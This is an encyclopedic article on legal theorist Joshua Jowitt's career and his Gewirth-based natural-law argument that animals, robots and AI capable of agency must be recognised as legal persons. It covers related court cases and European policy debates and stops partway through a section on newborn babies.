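# Joshua Jowitt: his career and his work on legal personhood for animals, robots and AI

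## Education, posts and teaching

Joshua Jowitt is a legal theorist and Senior Lecturer at Newcastle Law School, part of Newcastle University in England. He writes about who or what can hold legal rights, and argues that judges and legislators are not free to decide this as they please. In his view, the law must treat every being capable of agency as a legal person. Agency, in the philosophical sense he uses, means acting voluntarily for a purpose one has chosen. According to a briefing from Newcastle University, most of his work on nonhuman entities concerns animals and cerebral organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. His argument would also cover an artificial intelligence (AI) that was capable of agency.

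Jowitt's doctorate was on what makes a rule law, and he only later applied its method to legal personhood at any length. The Life Science Centre, a public science centre in Newcastle where he gave a talk, introduced him similarly in *The Elephant in the (Court)Room*, as a specialist in legal theory whose interest in how the law classes animals, rivers and AI grew out of that specialism.

### Legal persons and things

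In law, a person is any being or entity that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties, and it need not be human. Jowitt and the judge Colin Birss explain the idea in The Middle Templar (2024), the magazine of Middle Temple, one of the four Inns of Court to which barristers in England and Wales belong. They trace it to the *Institutes* of the Roman jurist Gaius, who divided everything into persons and things. On this scheme, a thing cannot hold rights because its owner's interests override everything else. The word "person" shares a root with "mask", and Jowitt and Birss think the comparison fits because an entity that wears the label becomes visible to the legal system.

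Some unusual things have been legal persons. Jowitt (2021), in *The legal definition of 'person' is still evolving*, mentions idols, corporations and ships, as well as the Whanganui River, which gained the status in New Zealand in 2017. Many human beings have lacked that status. Slavery relied on legal systems that refused to recognise the enslaved as legal persons, and married women in England lost much of their separate legal existence to their husbands.

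Jowitt and Birss use the example of *Bebb v The Law Society* (1914), in which the English courts upheld the rule that women could not practise law. Part of the reasoning was that if a woman lawyer married, her legal personhood would merge into her husband's, and the judges thought it improper to burden a future husband with contracts she had made before she met him. No woman could vote for Parliament until 1918, but by Jowitt and Birss's account a company at the time of the case had more rights than it has now, including a vote that someone cast on its behalf in the constituency where it was registered.

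So a human being could lack legal personhood, at least for some purposes, while a company had it. No judge in *Bebb* doubted that Gwyneth Bebb was human, and she kept other legal rights, such as the right not to be the victim of a crime. The judges withheld one particular capacity, for reasons that suited the society they lived in. Similarly, the philosopher of law Visa Kurki writes in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that the common law folded married women's status into their husbands' "in many regards", rather than in all. Jowitt and Birss conclude that legal personhood is an artefact, a label that goes with a specific set of rights or duties and implies nothing about the moral standing of whatever bears it.

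Lawyers do not entirely agree on how to define legal personhood. The loosest definition Kurki describes requires only a legal right or a legal duty. A stricter one requires both. A New York court took that view in 2014 when it refused rights to a chimpanzee on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear legal responsibilities. Babies cannot bear them either, so the stricter definition would deny them legal personhood. A third definition, strongest in continental Europe, treats legal personhood as the legal capacity to hold rights, which someone must have before they can hold any particular right. Slaves in the American South lacked that capacity, so they could not make an enforceable contract. Some scholars find all these definitions too undemanding and reserve the term for beings with robust protections. Jowitt and Birss define a legal person broadly, as anything that can bear rights, duties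 or both, which includes babies.

Kurki accounts for infants by distinguishing active from passive legal persons. An adult of sound mind is an active legal person, who makes her own decisions and is responsible for her actions. An infant is a passive one, with rights that others must administer. The distinction is also useful for animals, since people who want animals to have rights don't expect them to manage their own legal affairs.

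### Who decides

In much of his work, Jowitt tries to show that officials' discretion to grant legal personhood has limits. If the label is an artefact, it is natural to think that officials can give it to whatever they like. Jowitt and Birss report this as the common understanding, under which officials' discretion is absolute. Kurki uses the name "Anything-Goes View" for a closely related idea, that a legal system can give legal personhood to virtually anything. Understanding why Jowitt thinks the discretion is limited requires some knowledge of the oldest dispute in legal philosophy.

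Legal positivism is the view that whether a rule is law depends on social facts, such as who enacted it, and not necessarily on its moral merit. Jowitt's doctoral thesis, *The Necessary Moral Foundation of Law* (2018), begins with the version in John Austin's lectures, published in 1832. Austin held that a law is a command that a political superior gives to political inferiors and backs with the threat of a sanction. He treated whether the command is good as a separate question, because people's moral opinions have differed so much between ages, nations and neighbours that he saw no agreed human standard against which to test a statute. Later positivists mostly dropped the command theory but kept the claim that a rule need not be moral to be law.

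Natural law theory is the view that law and morality are necessarily connected. Its best-known early exponent is the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, but Jowitt's version is secular. He holds that a rule is legally valid only if it is morally permissible, and that we use human reason to find out what morality permits.

In his thesis, Jowitt uses the example of an Act of Parliament, passed by the proper procedure, that orders the execution of every blue-eyed baby at birth. He argues that this Act would not be law, whereas a positivist would call it a valid but monstrous law. He criticises Austin in particular, who seems to him to imply that an official who carried out the killings would have no reason to feel guilty, because the right body had passed the Act in the right way. That may be a fair criticism of Austin, but it does much less damage to positivism in general, because a positivist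 can call the Act law and still say that nobody should obey it. Jowitt would need to show that law claims an authority over our conduct that only morality can supply, which is what he set out to do at Durham.

The dispute bears directly on legal personhood. To determine whether an elephant is a legal person in New York, a positivist would look up what the legislature and the courts have decided. Jowitt thinks that doesn't settle the question, because the officials' answer may be legally wrong. His Newcastle University staff profile, *Dr Joshua Jowitt*, lists among his current interests the extent to which scholars who write about rights for nonhuman entities presuppose positivism.

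In his 2021 article, Jowitt cites the Somerset case of 1772, in which English judges challenged slavery long before any legislature abolished it, as a precedent for courts that hesitate over animals. The case shows that judges can act before legislatures. However, a positivist could accept this history and say that the judges used a discretion they had. Jowitt's training is relevant here because showing that they had no such choice requires a theory of legal validity.

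### Cambridge, Warwick and Durham

An online CV, hello.cv's *Joshua Jowitt*, lists an MA in law from Homerton College, Cambridge, and an LLM (a master's degree in law) in International Development Law and Human Rights from the University of Warwick, both without dates. Cambridge BA graduates can receive an MA after a few years without further study, so the first entry very probably stands for an undergraduate law degree. Jowitt's Newcastle profile mentions only his doctorate, so the two earlier degrees are likely but unconfirmed.

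Jowitt submitted his doctoral thesis, dated January 2018, to Durham Law School. His supervisors were Shaun Pattinson and Deryck Beyleveld, a long-standing defender of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. The thesis draws throughout on Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which holds that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents as well as its own. Jowitt argued that people make law, that people are agents, and that a rule which breaks the principle therefore cannot bind them. "Monkey See, Monkey Sue?", his 2016 article in the *Trinity College Law Review*, had already applied the principle to nonhuman agents, and he continued to discuss it after the doctorate.

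The online CV also lists him as a part-time tutor at Durham, again without dates. This was probably the small-group teaching that doctoral students in British law schools often do to earn money.

### Newcastle

Jowitt was at Newcastle before he finished at Durham. In the acknowledgements, he thanks the academic communities he belonged to while writing, the last of which is Newcastle Law School, so he was there by January 2018. He has since held three posts there, which can be dated only roughly, mostly from how he signed his articles. *'Machines Like Me' and the thorny issue of robot rights* (Jowitt, 2019) lists him as a Teaching Fellow in April 2019. He was a Lecturer by January 2021, and *The legal question of who is a person approaches reckoning* (Jowitt, 2022) gives the same title in June 2022. The Life Science Centre still called him a lecturer after he was shortlisted for a 2023 book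 prize, and the biographical note in The Middle Templar lists him as a Senior Lecturer in 2024. He was therefore promoted to Lecturer between spring 2019 and the start of 2021, and to Senior Lecturer most likely in 2023 or 2024.

He teaches three modules, according to Newcastle University: Law and Ethics in the first year, and Legal Theory and Animal Rights Law in the third. Animal Rights Law is close to his own research, and he also lectures on the subject as a visitor at other institutions in Britain and elsewhere in Europe.

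Jowitt wrote "Let them eat cases!" with H. Tyrrell for *The Law Teacher*, a journal of legal education. The article is about the gap between learning at school and learning at degree level, a practical concern in law because many students in England first study the subject at university. According to the note in The Middle Templar, he was himself the first in his family to go to university, and he remains heavily involved in outreach work to bring people from underrepresented groups into the study of law.

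Some of his teaching happens outside the university. The three articles that date his posts all appeared in *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for general readers. The one on robots starts from Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* and from what his friends say in the pub about the question, and the other two start from Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. His talk at the Life Science Centre, given with a Dr Dunn, was on animal sentience. He has also discussed legal personhood on a Newcastle University podcast, including the legal protection of animals and the legal questions that AI and lab-grown cells will raise.

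Jowitt is a chair of Juris North, a discussion group in legal and political philosophy, and used to help convene the jurisprudence sessions of the Society of Legal Scholars. With colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the University of Bristol, he has overseen a project to encourage discussion between analytic legal theorists, who mostly work by clarifying concepts, and critical legal theorists, who mostly study law as an exercise of power. Routledge was due to publish the resulting collection, *Dialogues in Jurisprudence*, in late 2026.

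### Visiting posts and fellowships

Jowitt has used nearly all of his visiting posts for a single project, which Newcastle University describes as an ethics-led approach to legal personhood. The posts are part of a recent revival of interest in the subject. Kurki says legal personhood was a fairly peripheral topic for decades, until arguments about animals, ecosystems and AI brought it back. Jowitt and Birss see less progress. Early in the twentieth century the French jurist René Demogue complained that hardly anybody studied questions of legal status, though they were fundamental to law, and Jowitt and Birss think he would find little changed.

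By 2024 he had been a visiting researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg and at the Cambridge Centre for Animal Rights Law. According to the centre's *Opportunities*, it hosts both academics and practitioners, who do their own research and join events such as its seminar series on animals, law and philosophy. In 2024 he also took up a visiting position at the Library of Congress in Washington, with funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public body.

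He is also an Academic Fellow of the Middle Temple, a role that keeps university lawyers in touch with the practising Bar. Newcastle University cites the fellowship and his membership of a Nuffield Council on Bioethics working group as evidence that his work has been well received in policy and practice. His article with Birss came out of a public conversation they held for the Inn on 18 April 2024 about whether a machine might be a person. Birss had sat in the Court of Appeal on a case about whether an AI system could be an inventor.

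In 2026 the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, paid for him to visit Germany to study German-language approaches to legal personhood. German lawyers have a word, *Rechtsfähigkeit*, for the capacity to hold rights, and Kurki notes that some continental codes of private law expressly include the notion. This makes the German tradition a good place to look for a theorist who wants to know whether officials may withhold that capacity from a being.

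Jowitt currently holds a Leverhulme Research Fellowship. The Leverhulme Trust gives these fellowships to experienced researchers whose routine duties have kept them from finishing an original piece of work, and it offered 123 for 2026–27, according to the University of St Andrews' *St Andrews celebrates Leverhulme Trust Success* (2026). Jowitt is using his to argue that the law must take account of moral reasons to get legal personhood right. The project is due to result in a second monograph, which is under contract with Hart.

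## The doctorate and first book: why an immoral rule is not law

Jowitt's doctoral thesis is about how law can give people a reason to act. A threat of punishment is a reason of a sort, but most people think a law also creates an obligation, which a robber's threat does not. Jowitt argues that a rule can create an obligation only if it is morally permissible, and that a rule which cannot create one is not law. His first book, *Agency, Morality and Law* (Jowitt, 2023), grew out of the thesis and makes the same central argument.

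He thinks that positivists have no good answer to the question. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, for example, traced the validity of each legal rule to a higher one. In Jowitt's illustration, the Licensing (Scotland) Act 2005 is law because the Scottish Parliament passed it, using its power under the Scotland Act 1998. The 1998 Act is law because the Westminster Parliament can make any law it likes. The chain stops at this last norm, which Kelsen called the basic norm and which he held that lawyers simply presuppose. Jowitt objects that this doesn't explain why anybody should obey it, particularly if they think the laws it produces are unjust. A positivist might reply that people obey out of habit or fear. That may explain their behaviour, but Jowitt is looking for a reason that they ought to accept.

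Jowitt finds it in the work of Alan Gewirth, author of *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth tried to derive a principle that everyone must accept, whatever their opinions, while Austin saw only moral disagreement.

### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth wanted to start his argument from something nobody could reject, so he chose action. Anyone who acts does so voluntarily and for a purpose, whatever they believe about morality. Jowitt follows Beyleveld's version of the argument, which has three stages and is made from the point of view of an agent thinking about her own situation.

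In stage one, the agent begins with the thought that she is doing X for some purpose, E. She must regard E as good, at least in the sense that she thinks it worth pursuing. But she can't pursue E, or anything else, without freedom and well-being. Freedom means controlling what she does by her own unforced choice, with knowledge of the relevant circumstances. Well-being covers the other general conditions of action, such as life, physical integrity, food, shelter and enough confidence to think she might succeed. She needs these things whatever her purpose is, so she must regard them as necessary goods. Capps and Pattinson explain in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism* that the goods an agent needs to act at all take priority over those she needs to keep her present level of success, which take priority over those she needs to improve on it.

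In stage two, she concludes that she has a right to freedom and well-being. If she denied this, she would have to accept that other people may take away things she has just recognised as necessary. This is not yet a moral right, because so far she has considered only her own needs. But Gewirth thinks it is more than a demand, because it rests on what she needs to act at all. According to Jowitt, she cannot waive it and remain an agent.

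In stage three, she asks why she has this right. Suppose she thinks it is because she owns land. She would then lose the right if she lost her land. But she would still be an agent, and by stage two every agent must claim the right. So owning land can't be the reason, and neither can her nationality, her sex or anything else that an agent might lack. Capps and Pattinson call this argument of Gewirth's the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency. She has to say that she has the right because she is an agent, and every other agent then has it for the same reason. This conclusion is the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC). An agent who rejects it contradicts herself, because she claims a right because she is an agent but denies it to other agents.

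Gewirth called this reasoning dialectical because each step is one that an agent must accept from her own point of view. When she calls her purpose good, it does not follow that it is good. A burglar has to regard the burglary as worth doing, but nobody else has to agree. Strictly speaking, Gewirth concludes only that no agent can consistently deny that agents have rights, not that they have them. Capps and Pattinson explain that the argument is dialectically necessary because it relies only on claims that every agent has to make. A dialectically contingent argument would start from beliefs that people happen to hold.

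In the thesis, Jowitt says that a natural law theory needs moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, and that human reason must be able to identify those truths. This creates a small difficulty for him, because Gewirth's argument is about what agents must accept, and it is not obvious that it can establish moral realism. According to the publisher's description of the paperback, *Agency, Morality and Law* (Jowitt, 2024), the theory instead requires a commitment to the existence of a supreme moral principle, which is closer to what Gewirth offers.

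### From morality to law

To apply the PGC to law, Jowitt needs a definition of law that positivists could also accept. He takes one from *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986), by Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword, who define law as the enterprise of governing human conduct by rules. This definition leaves open where the rules get their authority. Jowitt argues that a rule can't govern someone's conduct unless it gives that person an adequate reason to comply. The PGC gives every agent a reason not to violate it that excludes all competing reasons. A rule that requires a violation therefore gives nobody a reason to comply, so it can't govern conduct and is not law. Jowitt writes this priority of morality as (RM x, −Φ) > (RL x, Φ), which means that a moral reason for a person, x, not to do something, Φ, prevails over a legal reason to do it.

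A positivist is likely to resist the idea that a rule must succeed in giving people a good reason to follow it, because lawmakers might try to govern conduct by a rule that nobody ought to follow, and fail. In reply to another critic, the philosopher Brian Leiter, Jowitt compares law with a chair and argues that something that cannot support a person sitting on it is not a chair, whatever its form. The comparison doesn't help him much here, because wicked statutes have often governed conduct very effectively through fear. To exclude them, he has to say that fear is the wrong kind of reason, and that law must give people a reason that justifies their conduct as well as motivating it.

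Jowitt tries to derive this from the work of Joseph Raz, a leading positivist to whom he devotes two of the five numbered chapters listed by the bookseller Wildy. Raz held that law necessarily claims legitimate authority. Jowitt thinks this should have led Raz to natural law, because a rule that violates the PGC cannot have legitimate authority. But people can claim authority they don't have, so Raz could accept that the officials behind a wicked statute had no legitimate authority and still call the statute law.

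Jowitt's test of legal validity also comes from Beyleveld and Brownsword, and it has two parts, both of which a rule must pass:

1. The lawmakers must have authority under the PGC to make the rule. By Jowitt's account, they have it if they act in line with the PGC or make a sincere attempt to apply it. If they make no serious attempt and get it wrong, they abuse their authority.
2. The content of the rule must not violate the PGC.

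He compares the effect to that of a bill of rights, which also limits what a legislature can turn into law.

Suppose a parliament follows its usual procedure and passes a statute that allows people to own slaves and orders officials to return any who escape. If the members voted for it because slave labour was profitable, they made no serious attempt to respect the freedom and well-being of the people they enslaved, and they had no authority to pass it. They might instead have believed that the enslaved could not choose purposes of their own. It would be hard to believe this sincerely while legislating about escapes, since someone who plans an escape has a purpose. But even if they did, the statute would fail the second part of the test. An enslaved person cannot direct her life by her own unforced choices, and her owner can deprive her of food, shelter or physical safety. The statute permits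 others to take away what every agent must claim as a right, so it is not law. An official who refuses to return an escaped slave breaks no legal duty, and a judge has no discretion to enforce the statute.

A positivist would say the official does break the law, even if she is right to refuse, and this could matter a good deal if she later stood trial.

Most legislation is nothing like this, and the test leaves lawmakers plenty of room. As Jowitt notes, the PGC doesn't determine which side of the road people should drive on, but somebody has to choose. Reasonable people can also disagree about how the PGC applies in complicated cases. A rule's validity can also depend on circumstances, so a rule that lets people keep their surplus crops could be valid where food is plentiful and invalid where others would starve as a result.

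This flexibility helps Jowitt answer an objection from the American legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Coleman argued that law is redundant if it only repeats what people already have reason to do, and irrational to obey if it requires something else. Jowitt replies that the PGC excludes some rules but leaves legislatures to choose among many others. Law is useful even where it repeats morality, because people often fail to do what morality requires.

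Coleman is an inclusive positivist, and inclusive positivism is the main target of the thesis. Inclusive positivists think that morality can be a condition of legal validity, but only in legal systems that happen to adopt it as one. A constitution might, for instance, invalidate cruel punishments. Jowitt argues that lawmakers are agents, so the PGC binds them when they decide what counts as law, and if they can make compliance with it a condition of validity, they must. He calls the inclusive positivists' concession a Trojan horse, because once they allow morality as an optional condition, they can't stop it becoming a requirement. If Gewirth is right, this shows that lawmakers ought to adopt the PGC as a test of validity. To show that their rules are not law if they fail to adopt it, Jowitt still needs the claim that law must provide a justifying reason.

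### Objections and replies

Jowitt's whole account of law depends on the PGC, and many philosophers doubt Gewirth's argument for it. Capps and Pattinson, who are convinced by it, acknowledge that this kind of moral theory "attracts particular scepticism". They describe stage one as the least controversial part. Jowitt says we should accept the principle unless someone can prove it false. That standard seems lenient for an argument meant to derive morality from the bare fact of action.

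Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, objected to the step from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. By Jowitt's account, Williams accepted that agents want others to leave them free to act, but denied that one person's interest in freedom gives anyone else a reason to respect it. He also thought that an agent doesn't have to either forbid or permit interference, because she may have nothing to say on the matter.

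Jowitt replies that an agent who took this attitude would have to be indifferent to having her plans frustrated. Williams held that people pursue things because they see them as desirable, so he could not consistently describe an agent this way. Jowitt adds that anyone who considers interfering with another agent must either interfere and abandon their own claim to be left alone, or hold back and recognise the other agent's claim.

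Neither reply is convincing. Two people racing for the last seat on a train both want it, but neither has to think that the other has a duty to slow down. Someone who never claimed a right to be left alone has no such claim to give up. A defender of Gewirth could say that a seat is trivial, whereas freedom and well-being are necessary for all action. The agent's need is much greater, but it is still unclear why a great enough need should become a right.

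Williams also objected that a principle for abstract agents leaves out the attachments to friends and family that give people's lives meaning. Jowitt answers that this describes how people behave and has no bearing on how they ought to behave. He might have added that the PGC only limits what people may do, so it leaves them free to favour their friends in most of the ways Williams cared about.

David Enoch asked why an agent should care if she contradicts her own agency. As Jowitt reports it, Enoch's article "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) compared agency with chess. The rules of chess give someone a reason to try to win only if she has a reason to play, and people can play without caring about the game. Likewise, someone who learned that she would not count as an agent unless she behaved morally could decide not to care and call herself a "shmagent".

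Jowitt replies that a chess player can walk away from the board, but nobody can give up agency and still do things. Even an agent who cares very little about her agency needs freedom and well-being for whatever she does. He thinks "shmagent" is only another name for an agent, much as *Schnee* is another name for snow. This is a better reply than the one to Williams, since agency does seem impossible to escape. But Enoch had already argued that this makes no difference. A prisoner forced to play chess may have no reason to care who wins, and being unable to stop acting may likewise give us no reason to care about acting consistently.

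Jowitt also accuses Enoch of contradicting himself. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch argued that nobody can avoid deliberating about what to do, and that this justifies us in believing in normative truths, which are truths about what we have reason to do. Jowitt thinks this argument is close enough to Gewirth's view that Enoch should accept the PGC. The accusation seems unfair, because Enoch held that these truths do not reduce to anything else, so he could believe in them without thinking they follow from the nature of agency.

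Matthew Kramer criticises Gewirth and also defends inclusive positivism, so Jowitt has to answer him on both ethics and law. In ethics, Kramer believes that moral principles need no foundation in logic. He has a point, since torture is surely wrong because of what it does to the victim, and the torturer's self-contradiction seems irrelevant. Jowitt replies that if moral questions have correct answers, as Kramer thinks, there must be a rational way to identify them. That may be true, but people can reason about moral questions without deducing the answers from the nature of agency.

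Kramer argues that officials in a wicked regime might faithfully apply its rules out of prudence, because orderly government helps keep them in power. If so, a legal system can operate without moral motives. Jowitt says that the officials' motives don't matter. A judge's ruling that happens to comply with the PGC is consistent with his theory. If a ruling doesn't comply, it gives nobody a reason to obey it and is not law.

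Kramer also uses the example of a bank robber who lets his victim choose between complying and being shot. The robber addresses her as someone capable of choosing, yet his order creates no obligation, so Kramer argues that a regime could treat its subjects as agents without any moral consequences. Jowitt agrees that there is no obligation, but says this is because the order is immoral, and that the robber does not truly respect his victim's agency. Jowitt's answers to Kramer are consistent with each other, but they will mainly persuade people who already accept the PGC and think that law must create genuine obligations. He accuses Kramer of assuming positivism from the start, and Kramer could make a similar complaint about him.

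Gewirth's defenders have a more modest argument. Capps and Pattinson report that Beyleveld has combined stage one with the assumption that other people are worthy of equal concern and respect, which human rights instruments already make or imply. A court that accepted this assumption could reach the PGC without settling the dispute with Williams. But this would not be enough for Jowitt, because morality would then be a condition of validity only in legal systems that had committed themselves to the assumption, which is roughly what inclusive positivists already believe.

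### Reception

The thesis won the European Award for Legal Theory, whose jury called it "elegant and sophisticated", according to Newcastle University. The book came out in January 2023 in the European Academy of Legal Theory series. The Society of Legal Scholars shortlisted it for the 2023 Peter Birks Prize for Outstanding Legal Scholarship, and the Edinburgh Legal Theory Festival held a symposium on it in 2024.

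Jowitt's Newcastle University staff profile quotes two reviews of the book. The review in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence* calls it "methodologically rich" for connecting legal theory with moral philosophy and with metaethics, the study of what morality is. The review in *Jurisprudence* calls it a "well argued, compelling" attempt to draw attention to "a much-neglected tradition in legal theory". Universities naturally choose favourable quotations for staff profiles, and a reviewer could write either of these without accepting Gewirth's argument.

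## From apes to robots: extending the argument to AI

Gewirth's principle protects agents, who need not be human. Jowitt first explored what this means for animals, which had already been the subject of court cases, and then applied the same reasoning to robots and AI.

### Monkeys and chimpanzees

In 2011 a macaque in Indonesia took several pictures of himself with a camera belonging to the photographer David Slater. PETA, an American animal rights group, later sued Slater in California on behalf of the monkey, whom it identified as Naruto, and claimed that Naruto owned the copyright. A federal judge dismissed the claim in January 2016. "Monkey See, Monkey Sue?", Jowitt's article on Gewirth's principle and nonhuman agents, came out the same year, and its title very probably alludes to the case.

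Naruto lost again on appeal in 2018. The judges followed an earlier ruling about whales and dolphins and accepted that the US Constitution doesn't prevent an animal from suing, but they rejected Naruto's claim because the Copyright Act does not expressly allow animals to sue.

A case brought for a chimpanzee called Cecilia was more successful. She lived alone in a zoo in Mendoza, Argentina, after her companions died, and an association of animal rights lawyers sought a writ of habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful detention, on her behalf. In November 2016 the judge declared her a nonhuman legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil.

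*The Desirability of Legal Rights for Novel Beings* (Jowitt, 2021) discusses both cases and concludes that the law could recognise nonhuman agents as legal persons. Cecilia's case is good evidence for this, since a court recognised her as one, and in Naruto's case the obstacle was the wording of one statute. But Cecilia's case, like the Somerset ruling on slavery, doesn't show that judges are required to make such decisions, only that they can.

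The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) that policymakers must decide whether AI systems are more like tools or more like animals, and that it is easier to defend treating them as tools. Jowitt thinks that robots and apes, if they are agents, would have rights for the same reason that humans do, so his argument doesn't depend on a general resemblance between them.

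### Robots and novel beings

In his 2019 article about *Machines Like Me*, a novel in which synthetic humans go on sale in 1980s London, Jowitt asks why humans have rights. He thinks the common answer, that we have human rights because we are human, is circular, and compares it with the claim that women can't have the vote because they are women.

He then considers what else might separate us from machines. One candidate is natural procreation, but he asks what that would imply for the eight million people born through IVF. Another is being organic, but he points out that nobody thinks a person with a prosthetic limb or an artificial cornea is less human. These examples show only that a person can have an unusual origin or some artificial parts. He turns to Gewirth to argue that something built entirely from artificial parts could have rights. If we have rights because we can choose what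 to do, beyond impulse or reflex, then a robot that can do this has them too.

In Jowitt's view, a robot with rights would be an equal party to a dispute, so mistreating it would be more like mistreating a human than damaging a printer. Its rights would not always prevail, because rights often conflict and one side has to give way. He returned to the subject in 2023 with a chapter on droid rights for *Star Wars and Philosophy Strikes Back*.

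His academic work on AI was connected with a project on "novel beings" led by David Lawrence of the University of Edinburgh and Sarah Morley, Jowitt's colleague at Newcastle Law School. The Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research, supported its early stages. The project was about how the law, especially company law, should regulate the creation of new kinds of intelligent life. Jowitt's 2021 paper appeared in a special section of the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* that came out of the project. *Thing Rights* (2022), a blog post about the paper, quotes his list of novel beings, which includes robots, cyborgs, androids, AI and medically enhanced humans.

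In *Novel Beings*, Lawrence and Morley answer critics who think these questions are too remote to bother with. They argue that lawmakers usually act too late. Their example is the internet, which was so well established by the time Britain tried to control its content that people could easily get round the rules. They want to avoid this with intelligent machines. Their argument is sensible, but it only supports preparing for such machines, and legislators could do that by banning them.

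### The case for AI legal personhood

Jowitt makes his main argument about AI in *Assessing Contemporary Legislative Proposals for their compatibility with a natural law case* (Jowitt, 2021), which the journal *AI & Society* first published online in April 2020. It has four steps:

1. We have rights because we are agents.
2. We contradict ourselves if we claim rights on this basis and deny them to other agents, whatever their origins.
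3. If a legal system enforces rights only for legal persons, it must recognise all agents as legal persons.
4. A rule that denies agents this recognition is not valid law.

So if an AI system became an agent, the law would have to treat it as a legal person. Jowitt doesn't claim that any existing system qualifies.

He means "noumenal" or bare agency. Immanuel Kant used "noumenal" for things as they are in themselves, as opposed to how they appear to us. Jowitt uses it for what remains when we set aside all of an agent's particular characteristics. This is the agent's ability to choose to act because it desires some end, rather than from reflex or natural impulse. A being's body, species and manufacturer are therefore irrelevant.

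The first two steps come from Gewirth and are open to the objections that Williams and others made to his argument. Jowitt describes Gewirth's principle as a hypothetical imperative that applies to everyone. Most hypothetical imperatives apply only to people with a particular aim. For example, someone should take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. But Gewirth's principle applies to anyone who has any aim, and every agent has one.

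The third step is more practical. A legal system could in principle give agents enforceable rights without calling them legal persons, and Jowitt would have no complaint if it did. Ordinary cruelty laws would probably not be enough, because they impose duties on humans without giving the victim a claim of its own.

The fourth step depends on his theory of legal validity, and it could call existing laws into question. Utah passed a law in March 2024 that denies legal personhood to AI, as the Middle Templar's *Can a machine be a person* notes. The law also denies it to animals. If no AI system is yet an agent, Jowitt could accept the part about AI as valid for now, but it would stop being valid for any system that became an agent. If some animals are agents, the part about animals may already be partly invalid in his view.

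It is less clear whether Jowitt's argument would help Naruto. The Copyright Act did not mention animals, so it contained no ban on their suing that a court could refuse to apply as invalid. The court would have had to supply a right that no legislature had created, which is harder. Jowitt would presumably say that Gewirth's principle also binds judges and requires them to interpret silence in favour of agents. But copyright is hardly essential to a macaque's freedom or well-being, so Cecilia's claim to be released from a cage fits his theory much better.

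In the 2021 paper on novel beings, Jowitt makes the weaker claim that it is "at least morally desirable" for a legal system to recognise every noumenal agent as a legal person, insofar as the agent needs that status for its rights to be recognised. Many positivists could accept this, because it is only about what the law should be. On the stronger view, a judge who refuses to recognise an agent is mistaken about what the law already is.

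Jowitt seems to have written the weaker version first, so it probably wasn't a retreat, even though it came out in June 2021, more than a year after the stronger one went online. The latest access date he gives for a web source in the weaker paper is in April 2019, and Newcastle University lists it as a 2019 publication. By 2020 he was making the strong claim about animals as well. *Legal rights for animals* (Jowitt, 2020) describes legal rights for animals that are capable of agency as a logical necessity in any legal system.

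### Proposals in Europe

The *AI & Society* article ends by assessing proposals that were then before legislators in the UK and the EU. Jowitt asks whether the proposals are compatible with his argument and whether they allow for the possibility that an AI system will become an agent.

The best-known European proposal came in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. The Parliament was mainly interested in who should pay when a robot hurts somebody, whereas Jowitt's argument for calling robots persons is about what we would owe them. Under the Parliament's proposal, a robot could have become an electronic person without being an agent or gaining any right to freedom or well-being.

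In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, and rejected legal personhood for it. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* criticises that decision. More recently, in *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor found general resistance to AI personhood in EU regulation and concluded that courts are unlikely to adopt it without legislation. Britain has not recognised AI systems as legal persons either.

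### Who pays for the damage?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant responded to the 2017 proposal with an influential argument against AI legal personhood. They worried that people would use robots to avoid liability. Suppose a company's delivery robot injures a pedestrian. If the robot is a legal person, the company may tell the pedestrian to sue the robot, which has no money. A court can fine the robot but not collect the money, and it is hard to see what prison would mean for a machine.

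They pointed to the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to manage the world tin market. It ran up large debts and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Its creditors tried to sue the member states, but the English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. Courts can look behind a legal person to the people who control it, but they rarely do. An autonomous robot might have nobody giving it instructions.

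After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer bad advice, the airline suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, even though AI has no legal personhood. The tribunal rejected this argument.

In reply, Jowitt argues that Bryson and her co-authors define legal personhood too narrowly. They took a legal person to be an entity that can understand and exercise its rights and is subject to the usual legal sanctions. He maintains that bare agency is enough. This makes it easier for an AI agent to qualify, but it doesn't solve the problem of compensating the pedestrian.

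However, Jowitt could give a better answer. Bryson and her co-authors themselves stress that legal personhood is divisible, so a legal system can give an entity some rights and duties and withhold others. A legislature could give an AI agent a right not to be destroyed without good reason and still hold its manufacturer liable for accidents. The fear about liability is a good reason not to let companies transfer their duties to machines, but a much weaker reason to deny machines any rights.

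Jowitt disagrees more deeply with Bryson and her co-authors about what to do when rights conflict. They think the law should prefer a human over a machine when both have equally weighty moral rights, and they openly call this a mild kind of speciesism. Jowitt cannot accept this preference because his argument sets aside characteristics such as species.

Bryson has since hardened her position. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), she says that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that anything people can manufacture and copy quickly would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". The first claim needs more argument than she gives it there, but the second is a serious problem for Jowitt. If every copy of an AI agent has the same rights as a person, a company with enough computers could quickly create a million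 rights-holders. Gewirth did not have to consider this, because humans reproduce slowly and parents do not own their children.

### Newborn babies

Newborn babies are a difficult case for a theory that bases rights on agency, because they feel hunger and pain but, as far as anyone can tell, do not choose purposes and act on them.

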